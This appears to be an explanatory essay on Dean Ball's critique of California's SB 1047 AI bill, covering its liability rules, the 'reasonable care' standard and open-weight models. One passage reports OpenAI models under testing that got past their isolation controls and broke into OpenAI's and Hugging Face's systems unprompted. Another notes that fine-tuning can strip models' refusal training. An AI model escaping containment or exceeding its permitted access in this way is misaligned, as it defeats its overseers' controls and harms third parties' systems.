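# Dean Ball's critique of SB 1047's liability and "reasonable care" standard

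## What SB 1047 required of AI developers

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses passed the final text at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

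*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis for an April hearing, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In California, sponsoring a bill means working with the legislator to write it and get it passed. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations against the bill.

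Dean W. Ball attacked SB 1047 the week it was introduced. He writes Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, and at the time he worked on state and local government at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. In his newsletter article *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, he noted that he was not writing on behalf of Hoover or Stanford, and warned that he was not a lawyer and might get legal nuances wrong. Within months he had joined the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sat. Ball kept writing about SB 1047 until the veto. Legislators rewrote the bill several times during those months, so an objection to one version may not apply to the next.

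### Terms from tort law

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. For example, a driver who backs into a parked car commits a tort and owes the owner for the damage, whether or not the police get involved.

Most claims over accidents rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Reasonable care means the precautions that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. A shopkeeper who sees oil on the floor and leaves it there all afternoon is negligent towards a customer who slips on it. If the shopkeeper had mopped it up promptly and put out a sign, a customer who slipped anyway would probably have no claim.

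Under strict liability, a person can be liable for harm no matter how careful they were. In California, for example, a dog's owner is generally liable for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before and the owner had it on a leash.

California's Civil Code already holds people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", as the Senate Judiciary Committee staff pointed out. SB 1047 would have kept that general rule and added duties to it. In the final version, those duties were written in the language of negligence, which the original bill had not used.

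### The text from February to June

The February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2024, or if it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as such a model on common benchmarks. The text set no dollar threshold.

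Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant finding that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications by others. A model had a hazardous capability if it could enable mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks doing at least $500 million of damage, or similarly grave harms in a way that would be significantly harder without a covered model. A developer that made the finding had to certify its basis to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury. Ball read the perjury penalty as a threat of felony charges for honest mistakes.

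A developer that could not make the finding could still train its model, but it first had to put in place cybersecurity protections, a means of shutting the model down, and a written safety and security protocol. It also had to follow a broad body of official and industry guidance. After training, it tested the model and tried again to make the finding. If it failed a second time, it could release the model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. The Senate Judiciary Committee staff expected most developers to take this second path, since few could make the finding about a model that did not yet exist. By March the bill also covered good-faith errors. A developer that made one counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

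Senators then renamed the finding a "limited duty exemption" and changed the test for it. A draft from the California Legislature shows that "provide reasonable assurance" replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility."

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption. Its staff wrote in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that asking for a safety assessment of an untrained model was confusing, and that it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill based on the risks of all models above a certain size. Every developer of a covered model would now have to write a protocol that gave reasonable assurance that the model would not pose "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". By this stage a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million in computing power to train.

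### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, in a letter on 23 July that it would not support the bill as it stood. It would commit to supporting the bill only if legislators made all the changes it proposed.

Anthropic's main complaint was about what it called "pre-harm enforcement". The state could sue for large penalties over the adequacy of a developer's protocol even if nothing had gone wrong, in a field where nobody yet knew the best practices. As evidence, Anthropic said that its leaders had spent months drafting a comparable policy, and that the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities.

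Anthropic proposed that each developer publish a protocol and choose what it contained. Before any harm occurred, the state would step in only if a developer had no protocol, failed to implement the one it had, or made false statements about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

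Wiener's amendments of 15 August made substantial concessions. Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, summarised them in its *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout and made the quality of the protocol a factor in judging that care. Civil penalties against developers now depended on actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They also removed an unrelated rule that developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices, along with the references to perjury. The rules for a new model would apply to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) only if it cost more than $10 million. Anthropic had wanted the threshold to be $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

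The amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division, as Anthropic had asked. They kept the Board of Frontier Models, which the Assembly committee had created in June to supervise the Division, and expanded it from five members to nine. The state's existing Government Operations Agency took over the Division's main tasks of updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing binding rules for auditors. Anthropic had wanted to give the agency only one of these powers, raising the computing threshold.

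Other requests failed. Developers still had 72 hours to report a safety incident, although Anthropic had asked for 15 days. Cloud companies still had to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The whistleblower rules still covered contractors, and the definition of critical harm kept its catch-all clause. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said that its benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain.

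The main changes look like this side by side:

| | February (as introduced) | June (Assembly committee) | August (final text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" against unreasonable risk |
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million |
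| Fine-tuned model that counts as new | No separate threshold | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member Board | Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member Board |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 10% and 30% of development cost, excluding labour | 10% and 30% of development cost, excluding labour | 10% and 30% of the cost of training compute |
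| Penalty without harm or imminent risk | Possible | Possible | Not possible |

### What the final text covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to Newsom, allowed the Government Operations Agency to change the computing thresholds that defined a covered model, starting in 2027. The dollar thresholds could change only with inflation, unless the legislature passed a new law.

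Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut down the copies it controlled, and adopt a safety and security protocol. The developer had a duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", and the protocol had to specify protections that would satisfy this duty if they worked. The protocol also had to describe the tests for that risk and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full one on request.

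Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. From 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and a senior executive would sign an annual statement to the Attorney General.

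"Critical harm" meant any of four things, if a covered model or a derivative of one caused or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave "precise instructions" for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where its conduct led to death, great bodily injury or loss of or damage to property, and would have been a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence (or soliciting or abetting one) had a human done it;
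- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill defined neither "mass casualties" nor "materially enabled".

The bill excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model. Calvin said this would not exclude, for example, harm from a model that pieced together a bioweapon recipe from obscure virology papers, because an ordinary person could not do the same. The second was harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause the harm. The third was harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled.

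Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned copies. The clause on fine-tuning is oddly drafted. Read literally, it covers only copies that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, which would exclude the cheap modifications anyone can make to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are free to download. Calvin explained the $10 million figure differently, saying that anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning had no obligations of their own.

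### Who could sue, and when

Under the bill, only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking its safety duties. Employees could go to court over retaliation for whistleblowing. The bill gave victims of an AI-related disaster no new right to sue, but it left their existing rights under tort law intact.

A developer faced a civil penalty only if its violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety, on or after 1 January 2026. The injury did not have to be a critical harm, so a breach of the safety duties that led to a single death could bring a penalty. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General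 could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which had no such cap. Auditors and cloud companies faced much smaller fines, capped at $10 million for related violations. The bill voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers.

The Attorney General could also act before anyone was hurt, by seeking penalties for imminent risks or by asking a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The February text had allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent threat, and had put no such condition on penalties. The final text applied the condition to penalties and removed it from injunctions. According to Calvin, courts would still have required a threat of irreparable injury, because California law already requires that of anyone seeking an injunction. Anthropic accepted that the injunction power was much narrower than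 the old pre-harm enforcement but still thought the state could overreach with it.

In any of these cases a court might have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a phrase whose meaning became a dispute of its own. The California Legislature listed four considerations, "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
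- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

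## Whether developers should answer for misuse of their models

Ball's first objection to SB 1047 was that nobody can rule out the misuse of a general-purpose tool. The February text gave the lightest treatment to developers who could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, and Ball asked in Hyperdimensional how anyone would do that for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The danger would depend partly on how well each hospital or water company protected itself, which an AI developer cannot know. Before training, the developer could also predict only a model's rough scores on standard tests, not every skill it would pick up.

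### The wastewater email

Ball illustrated the problem with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He imagined a hacker with poor English who claims to be the IT director of a wastewater treatment plant and asks for an email telling all employees to reset their passwords. Ball tried the request, and GPT-4 wrote the email. A real hacker would only have needed to add a malicious link and fake the sender's address. GPT-4 could not have detected the deception, because an honest IT director might make the same request.

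It is less clear that the bill would have held OpenAI responsible for this. The February text counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", and a cyberattack had to do at least $500 million of damage. Ball thought the dollar figure gave developers little protection. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a May 2024 debate with Calvin, he said that knocking out a wastewater plant's computers for a couple of days could cost that much, depending on how one counted the damage, and that "critical infrastructure" included hospitals, banks and telephone networks. The "significantly more difficult" condition is a bigger problem for his argument, because criminals were sending fake password emails long before GPT-4, and a hacker with poor English can ask a friend for help. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*,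 which the economics blog Marginal Revolution published in April 2024, Ball claimed only that such an email would "quite possibly" count.

He also compared AI developers with computer makers. Apple cannot guarantee that nobody will use a MacBook to cause serious harm, and every cybercrime requires a computer. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had needed to give such a guarantee and risk jail. No version of SB 1047 required a guarantee, since even the February text let developers release a model with safeguards when they could not make the safety finding. But the comparison does show a weakness in the February test. It measured how much harder a crime would be without any covered model, rather than without the particular one the criminal used, and every manufacturer's computers would fail a similar test.

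Calvin preferred a comparison with plutonium. Governments put duties on the people who enrich nuclear material as well as prosecuting terrorists who use it, and he thought the largest AI models belonged in the same small group of technologies. Ball accepted the general idea but pointed out that nobody uses plutonium on their phone. He said regulating the model was "like regulating metallurgy rather than missiles." He wanted rules closer to the weapon itself, and praised a new Biden administration policy that required federally funded biologists to use DNA synthesis providers that screen for known threats.

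Ball's example works well for biology, where an attacker needs physical materials and a supplier can refuse to sell them. It works less well for his own wastewater case, because no supplier can screen a hacker who needs little more than a computer and an internet connection.

### The exchange with Zvi Mowshowitz

Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator who worries far more than Ball does about AI causing human extinction, answered the February article in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024). He thought the bill was a good-faith start with too many loopholes, and that Ball's description did not match it. Ball replied the following week in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* (2024).

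Ball and Mowshowitz disagreed about which models the bill covered. Ball objected to the clause covering any model that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. Open-weight developers were already matching GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with models a small fraction of its size, so he expected start-ups to reach the bill's threshold too. Mowshowitz replied that at most three existing models would plausibly qualify: GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and perhaps Anthropic's Claude. None of them was open-weight, and he thought the next developers to qualify would most likely be Meta and the French company Mistral, "not small start-ups". Ball pointed out that Mistral was less than a year old and almost certainly had fewer than 50 employees.

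Mowshowitz was right about February 2024, but Ball was asking about later years, and the bill's backers came to share some of his concern. In August, Calvin said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* that online critics had helped persuade them that a fixed computing threshold would cover more and more developers as computing got cheaper. The $100 million threshold addressed this problem.

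The bill's text supports Ball's claim that developers had duties before training began. Mowshowitz wrote that he could see no such rule, and that a developer unable to show in advance that its model was safe could wait and certify it after training. Ball answered by quoting the list of duties that a developer without a safety finding had to meet "before initiating training". One was not to begin training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

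Ball did exaggerate another of these duties, the duty to implement "all covered guidance". He said this meant anything recommended by the state, the federal standards institute NIST or various experts, and suggested sarcastically that their recommendations would conflict. Mowshowitz quoted the definition, which covered official guidance only if it was "applicable".

Mowshowitz complained more broadly that Ball read the bill as if officials would enforce every word of it. If governments treated all laws that way, he wrote, everyone would be in jail within the week. Ball saw no other practical way to analyse a bill on a subject with so little case law. He said officials do sometimes enforce the letter of the law, and gave building nuclear power plants as an example. When they don't, someone has to choose whom to pursue, and he expected politics to influence the choice. Courts might eventually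 settle on a sensible reading, but young companies could go bankrupt paying for the lawsuits.

That is a good reason for a developer to plan around the bill's text rather than rely on officials' good sense. But Ball did not apply this principle consistently. He left the bill's very broad definition of artificial intelligence out of his critique because he expected courts to narrow it, and he read the bill more harshly on perjury than its words supported.

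### The perjury claim

Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that a developer who certified a model as safe and turned out to be wrong "would be guilty of a felony", and in the rebuttal he wrote that the developer would risk four years in jail.

Perjury means swearing to something one knows is false, so a developer who honestly but mistakenly believed its model was safe would not have committed it, even if the model later helped cause a catastrophe. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball himself asked how "an inherently uncertain claim about the future" could count as knowingly false, and allowed that the provision might not stand. He said he would still read the bill as written, but the bill as written relied on the existing crime of perjury, which requires knowing that the statement is false.

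Ball could have pressed a smaller objection. An executive who signed a certificate after seeing some worrying test results might fear that a prosecutor would later accuse her of knowing it was false, which could make honest people reluctant to sign. By May, Ball was conceding that "the perjury thing is complicated", and the August amendments removed the perjury provision.

### Open-weight models

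Ball's critique was stronger for open-weight models. For a model released without a safety finding, the February text required safeguards to prevent people from using the model, or a modified version, to cause a critical harm, and to make the model's actions traceable as far as reasonably possible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for suspicious requests and cut off the people who make them, but it cannot do this when people run their own copies of published weights, and it cannot get those copies back.

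Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the debates between Ball and Calvin, cited research from FAR AI in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, sometimes without the user intending it.

Mowshowitz wrote that people who called the bill a ban on open source were in effect admitting that nothing could make such models safe. He took this as an argument against releasing dangerous weights, not against the bill. Ball did not think that every model should be open. He told The Cognitive Revolution in May that he would not want Meta to release, the next day, a model that could find unknown software flaws, and that he doubted it would, given its responsibilities to shareholders. Calvin was less willing to rely on Mark Zuckerberg's judgement, especially if a rival had just released a bigger model. Ball and Calvin disagreed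 less than the talk of a ban suggested. Both could imagine a model too dangerous to publish, but Calvin wanted the law to influence that decision, while Ball feared that legislation would keep the industry from changing.

The bill's supporters had several answers for open-weight developers. One was that the final text limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. This spared developers an impossible task, but they could still face claims over other copies.

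SB 1047 set a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, above which the company doing the fine-tuning took on its own duties. Labenz, who supported the final bill, thought the figure was too high and possibly unfair to Meta, because most fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of that. Ball agreed that Meta would remain responsible for the vast majority of modified versions of its next Llama model. Calvin replied in the Cognitive Revolution debate that Meta would have to show it had taken reasonable care when it released the original model, not guarantee anything about the modified versions.

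The most hopeful answer was tamper-resistant safeguards, a way of training a model so that later fine-tuning cannot easily restore its dangerous abilities. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had been working on them with colleagues. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, said that progress on such safeguards would be the best result he could hope for from SB 1047. Ball thought they could come close to solving the problem. If they worked, open-weight developers would know what reasonable care required of them, and anyone who spent a large sum to remove the safeguards would be responsible for the consequences.

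Ball was not confident they would work, and noted that the new method seemed to make models slightly less capable. In *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024), he complained that the bill did not say how much performance a developer had to sacrifice for safety. He also worried that the state's rules for auditors might require records of how people used a model, which an open-weight developer does not have.

### The burden of proof

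By August 2024, Ball considered the bill much improved but still opposed it. He argued in *SB 1047 is Amended* that the American software industry had developed under broad liability waivers and the freedom to release products without asking permission. He called SB 1047 only "a light attack" on that system, but thought even that was a radical step that might lead to others. He therefore believed its supporters had to meet "a high burden of proof" that weakening the system was necessary. He wrote that warnings from eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton were a kind of evidence, but nowhere near enough.

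Ball said that if AI became so dangerous that releasing it without mandatory testing was wildly irresponsible, something like the amended SB 1047 would be "among the lightest touch ways" of dealing with the problem. He did not believe the world had reached that point, but promised to update his views if new evidence appeared. In the debate that month, he said he was undecided about whether AI would keep improving quickly or level off.

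Calvin disputed Ball's starting point, telling the podcast 80,000 Hours that the common law (law that judges make through their decisions) has no exemption for harm caused by a computer. Ball's own position had shifted. In May he said that a developer whose model helped cause a catastrophe would "for sure" be sued, and asked what the bill would add. In August he stressed how hard it is to win a negligence case against a software company. Both can be true, since people can sue and lose. But if victims would usually lose, existing law gives developers less reason to be careful than Ball had suggested in May.

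Calvin also argued that a licensing system burdens every developer from the start, whereas under SB 1047 a company whose models caused no severe harm would have nothing to pay for. This leaves out the cost of audits, protocols and lawyers, which developers would bear in any case. Ball was more worried about litigation. In the Cognitive Revolution debate, he described an ambitious California prosecutor who brings a novel case after a cyberattack in which AI played some unclear part. Investigators might know that the hacker had used GPT-4 but not what output he had received. Even if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, one judge's poor ruling in such a case could set the standard for the whole country.

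Calvin's other reply was that waiting carried risks. After a disaster, or once officials saw something that frightened them, he expected a response like the Patriot Act, the surveillance law Congress passed within weeks of the September 11 attacks. A few people in national security would make the decisions, without the months of public argument that had improved SB 1047. He compared the bill to starting work on a vaccine when a new virus appears, before anyone knows whether it will spread.

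Ball agreed that this was the main drawback of his approach. He trusted Congress to act once the danger was clear, and saw the response to COVID-19 as proof that the American government could change course very quickly. But Newman said governments had spent enormous sums on the pandemic and then neglected much cheaper preparations for the next one, such as better monitoring and nasal vaccines.

### What AI models have done since

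Evidence that AI can help with cyberattacks has since become much stronger. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into American government systems, as Porcaro recounts in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown software flaws on its own, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic considered the model too powerful to release to the public, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* warned that such abilities could be used against banks, hospitals and energy supplies. In October, a hacker used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites, according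 to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

One incident involved no malicious user. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned down when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI described the episode in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, according to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites. In his April 2024 email, Ball had dismissed models that commit crimes on their own as "the stuff of science fiction". The models reportedly took little more than the answers to a hacking test, so the damage was small, but this was the kind of behaviour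 he had in mind.

None of these accounts describes mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and the same tools help defenders. Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) notes that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and then fixed them. *The Myths of Mythos*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, points out that China had already hacked tens of millions of household devices and some critical infrastructure without such tools, and says it is unclear how much worse the tools will make things.

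The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In the May 2024 debate, Calvin himself cited an OpenAI study in which GPT-4 helped people very little beyond what they could find on Google, and Ball said other obstacles mattered more than access to a model. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, says leading developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled biological, chemical or cyber attack as a credible concern. Their judgement about what could happen is weaker evidence than a measured increase in what an attacker can do.

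Ball has changed his tone on the risks. In December 2025, he called the use of AI for bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously", according to the notes for 80,000 Hours' *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*. He thought some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years, but still opposed regulating it at that point. In June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said that models with "scary cyber capabilities" had arrived about when he had expected, and that he had expected biology to probably follow soon after. He still called himself a "spiritual supporter" of open source, but described the economics and national security realities as "pretty rough". He now leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, which gives him a closer view of new models and a stake in how governments treat their developers.

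The new evidence meets much of Ball's demand for proof of danger, but it does not settle whether liability is the right remedy. Ball took the fact that nobody can rule out harm as a reason not to hold developers responsible, while Porcaro argues that it is a reason for courts to treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, a legal category that usually brings strict liability. That would burden developers far more than SB 1047 would have.

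Calvin's warning about hasty government action also looks better than it did in 2024. The White House intervened in the release of Mythos without any specific legal authority or fixed thresholds, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, and Ball called the result "informal" and "highly improvised". In his June 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he also expressed alarm at an executive order on cybersecurity, under which intelligence agencies would test new models in a voluntary programme with classified details. Calvin had expected something like this even if SB 1047 became law, so it is weak evidence about what harm the veto did.

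## Whether "reasonable care" was a workable standard

Ball complained from the start that developers could not know what SB 1047 required of them. The August 2024 amendments adopted "reasonable care", a phrase courts had long used, but he wrote in *SB 1047 is Amended* that almost none of the terms were clear. He argued that AI had no accepted safety standards to define "reasonable care", and that nobody knew what "materially enabled" meant. He thought state guidelines would fill the gap and become rules, and that juries might blame developers for almost any disaster.

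### Missing safety standards

In an established profession, a court can judge care by what competent people normally do. A surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient, for example, has broken a rule that every hospital follows. Ball wrote that SB 1047, by contrast, "mandates AI safety standards that simply do not exist." The law professors Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein discussed the bill with Ball in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), a Lawfare podcast, where Frazier similarly said nobody knew which tests would reveal whether a model was going to cause critical harm.

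Ball's wording was too strong for the final text, which let each developer choose its own tests and safeguards. The developer only had to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as NIST. But a company that chooses its own precautions still has to guess whether a court will find them adequate. The bill required courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of developers of "comparably powerful models", and for the company with the most powerful model, there may be no such developers.

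Negligence law offers a rough method for new situations. Judge Learned Hand expressed it as a formula in 1947, and legal scholars now usually say that a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution for which B < P × L. B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is how much it would lower the probability of an accident, and L is the loss if the accident happens. This partly answers Ball's complaint that the bill ignored the trade-off between safety and performance, because lost performance is part of B. The formula doesn't help much if nobody can estimate P, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to estimate it from.

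### "Materially enabled" and "precise instructions"

The bill also left open how much a model had to contribute to a harm. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), took "materially enabled" to mean a significant contribution that was "counterfactually important to the outcome", so that the outcome would have been different without it. That is a sensible reading, but the words "counterfactually important" aren't in the bill, and a contribution can be significant without changing the outcome. For example, a model might save skilled hackers two weeks of work on an attack they would have carried out anyway.

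In an earlier interview, Wiener told Frazier that he did not consider the bill ambiguous. Rozenshtein said that legislators often find their own bills clearer than other readers do.

Ball's scenario of an ambitious prosecutor with incomplete evidence depended on this gap, because a judge would have to decide what "materially enabled" meant and how much evidence would prove it. In the August debate on The Cognitive Revolution, Ball called this uncertainty "a bomb that's just sitting there", though he acknowledged that Calvin had worked hard to make the phrase precise. Calvin replied that one big case can also shape ordinary tort law for years.

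Ball went too far in saying that such a judge would set the national standard. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and courts elsewhere need not follow California's, though a developer that sells the same model everywhere might still adapt to the strictest ruling. The phrase "materially enabled" is also not much less exact than existing law, since California courts already ask whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing harm. But courts have decades of cases interpreting "substantial factor" and would have had none interpreting "materially enabled".

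Under the text that the California Legislature passed, providing instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure was not a critical harm unless the attack resulted in mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Instructions that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. Ball left out the casualty and damage requirement when he wrote that a critical harm "includes 'providing precise instructions'" for such an attack, and that users could trick nearly any existing model into giving them.

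A narrower version of Ball's point holds. The bill required developers to guard against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so whether a model would give attack instructions would have mattered before anyone used them. As Ball said, courts would also have had to decide how detailed instructions must be to count as "precise".

### State guidelines

SB 1047 required the Government Operations Agency to issue annual guidance on preventing critical harms, subject to approval by the Board of Frontier Models. Ball predicted that this guidance would "become de facto rules", whether or not it had legal force. He called this "soft law", which he said was flexible but lent itself to arbitrary government.

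Ball gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who had said she liked open-source AI but would look unfavourably on companies that started open and later closed their models. He imagined Meta deciding its next model was too dangerous to release openly, but fearing the commission would punish it for holding the model back. Informal guidance from one part of government could then undermine safety advice from another.

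Ball also doubted that the agency was suited to the job, since it mainly handled internal services such as personnel and IT. He thought lawyers, teachers, hospitals and government employees might press the state to restrict AI to protect their jobs or incomes. Alternatively, officials who knew far less than the companies might write bland memos full of flowcharts, and everyone would comply on paper but miss the real danger. But he said the amendments had made him significantly less worried about political pressure on the agency, and that some guidelines were probably necessary, preferably from the federal AI Safety Institute.

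The bill's final text partly supports Ball. Developers only had to consider the state's guidance, but that guidance could include "more specific components of, or requirements under," their legal duties. Courts would probably also have given it weight, making it harder for a developer that ignored it and then had an accident to defend itself. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that judges generally treat a company's failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

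But the more weight courts gave the guidance, the weaker Ball's complaint about missing standards would have been. He could still object to California writing the standards, or to anyone writing them so early, but developers could not have clear standards unless someone wrote them. The timetable was a more practical problem, because penalties could apply to harm from 1 January 2026, while the agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue its first guidance. For up to a year, developers could have faced penalties without knowing what the state advised.

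### Safety plans and strict liability

Ball had hoped that a developer's safety plan, which the bill called its safety and security protocol, would settle most questions of liability. He thought Anthropic's proposed amendments would do this, though he noted that others read them differently. On his reading, a developer would be liable if its model caused a critical harm and its plan was weaker than those of its peers. The final text instead made the plan one of several considerations, and Ball feared the result would be "in essence, strict liability", especially for developers of open-weight models.

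The bill would have required the state to prove that a developer had failed to take reasonable care, so legally it did not create strict liability. Ball worried that after a catastrophe, a jury might see any precaution the developer had skipped as an obvious mistake. Each year, a developer would also have had to give the Attorney General an assessment of the risk that its protocol was insufficient to prevent critical harm. Ball expected the state to use these statements as evidence against open-weight developers, who would have to admit that their models were harder to secure.

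But hindsight is a danger in any negligence case, and Ball gave no evidence that juries would be worse at judging AI developers than, say, hospitals or chemical plants.

Ball was also more positive about the plans after the veto. On the Lawfare podcast in October, he called publishing them "a good idea in general" and said it would have helped clarify the reasonable care standard. He said a court's view of a developer's care would have depended "in large part" on how its plan compared with its peers' plans. This is hard to reconcile with the fear of strict liability he had expressed in August, but it is closer to the bill's text, since three of the four considerations listed there concerned the plans. He did not withdraw his other objections, and repeated that nobody knew what "materially enabled" meant.

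### The answer from existing law

Supporters replied that developers already had to take reasonable care. Negligence law covers anyone whose activities put other people at foreseeable risk, including companies in industries that did not exist when judges developed the rules. Calvin accepted that the standard was vague but called this "both a bug and a feature". A fixed list of tests might be out of date within a year, whereas a court can ask what a careful developer would have done given what was known at the time.

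Calvin also saw value in writing the duty down, because executives who might overlook a general common-law principle would notice a statute that named cybersecurity, testing and misuse as things they had to consider.

Ball thought existing law was less clear. He objected to Wiener's claim that SB 1047 created "profoundly" narrower liability than developers already faced. Negligence suits against software companies rarely succeed, so he thought courts might treat AI the same way without the bill. He said SB 1047 makes the duty to take reasonable care "a certainty."

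Calvin agreed that few such suits had succeeded, but he said this was because it is hard to prove what was foreseeable and what caused the harm. The liability waivers in software licences would not protect a developer from claims by those who never agreed to the licence, such as a bank that hackers attack with the developer's AI model. He expected courts to be more willing to find someone responsible after a catastrophe, and pointed to the opioid lawsuits against Purdue Pharma as a comparison, since they had once looked hard to win. The comparison is imperfect, because the plaintiffs accused Purdue of misleading doctors about addiction, which is a clearer wrong than releasing a model that someone else misuses.

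The standard of care was old, but the bill changed how it could be enforced. Rozenshtein described the bill as a kind of statutory negligence that the government could enforce even without a specific harm, and both Frazier and Ball agreed. Ordinarily, nobody can sue for negligence over an accident that has not happened, but under the bill the Attorney General could have acted before anyone was hurt.

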